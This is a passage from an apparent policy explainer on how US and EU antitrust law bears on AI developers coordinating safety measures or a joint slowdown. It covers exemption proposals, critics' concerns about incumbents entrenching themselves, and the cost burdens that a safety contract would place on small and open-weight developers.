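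Felstead also mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act, under which the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims. Such an agreement might even cover a joint pause, but it would need the administration's support.

### Europe

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty contains a similar ban, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. An agreement can escape the ban if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. A separate exemption covers joint research, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%.

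In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission also told the companies that some of their cooperation was acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. To reduce the risk of a similar violation, AI developers who adopt common safeguards should describe each one as a minimum and state that any developer may do more.

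Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that EU regulators are unlikely to welcome an agreement among developers to slow down. An exemption from US antitrust law would also not protect developers in Europe.

### The argument over a new exemption

Amodei asked in September for an exemption from competition law that would let rivals coordinate a slower pace. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. Felstead gives the main argument in favour, which is that most safety cooperation may well be lawful, but a company may decide not to try it because it would face an investigation, bad publicity and triple damages if its lawyers were wrong.

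This is hard to test, because cooperation that never happened leaves little evidence. Anthropic told the government in 2024 that it wanted guidance on what developers could do together. But the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, all without an exemption. When Felstead wrote in late 2025, no frontier developer seemed to have asked for a business review letter, and he suggests they may have feared an unclear answer. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate implies.

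Critics suspect the companies' motives. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want an antitrust exemption and new regulations together, because regulation could protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

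Companies have misused safety standards before. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association to keep plastic pipes out of its model electrical code. They argued that plastic was a fire hazard and won by 394 votes to 390. A jury later awarded a plastic-pipe maker $3.8 million in damages, before tripling, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988.

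An AI safety contract could exclude small developers through its costs alone. Suppose each member pays $5 million a year for an audit and loses $12.5 million a year by setting aside a $250 million bond. The total of $17.5 million is 0.04% of revenue for a developer with sales of $40 billion, but 17.5% for one with sales of $100 million. Making the bond proportional to revenue would remove most of the difference.

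Developers of open-weight models also can't switch a model off or monitor its use after release, so a contract that required either would exclude them however careful they were. Nolan found similar worries about the government's voluntary review of frontier models, which appears to leave out open-weight models. That could spare their developers a burden, but it could also push customers towards closed models that seem to have official approval. A safety contract should offer open-weight developers duties they can meet, such as outside testing before release, and should require urgent warnings to be sent to non-members.

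Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's collection rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance, which agencies can change more easily than Congress can change a law. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose this small panel, though it describes the members as politically mixed. Guidance leaves a large gap because it doesn't stop private lawsuits like the one filed in September.

The Law Reform Institute's draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act would fill much of that gap. It would exempt the exchange of information and assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a frontier model risk, but the agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The objection that the exemption would entrench incumbents is weak because it is so narrow, and warning a rival about a faulty filter doesn't keep anyone out of the market. But the draft doesn't clearly cover a joint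 pause, which is what Amodei asked for.

Felstead suggests amending the research Act to allow pauses that are transparent, time-limited, open to review and tied to specific dangers. Someone would still have to decide whether a danger was serious enough, and competitors have an obvious interest in that decision. A pause required by law would avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a legal order isn't making an agreement with its rivals.
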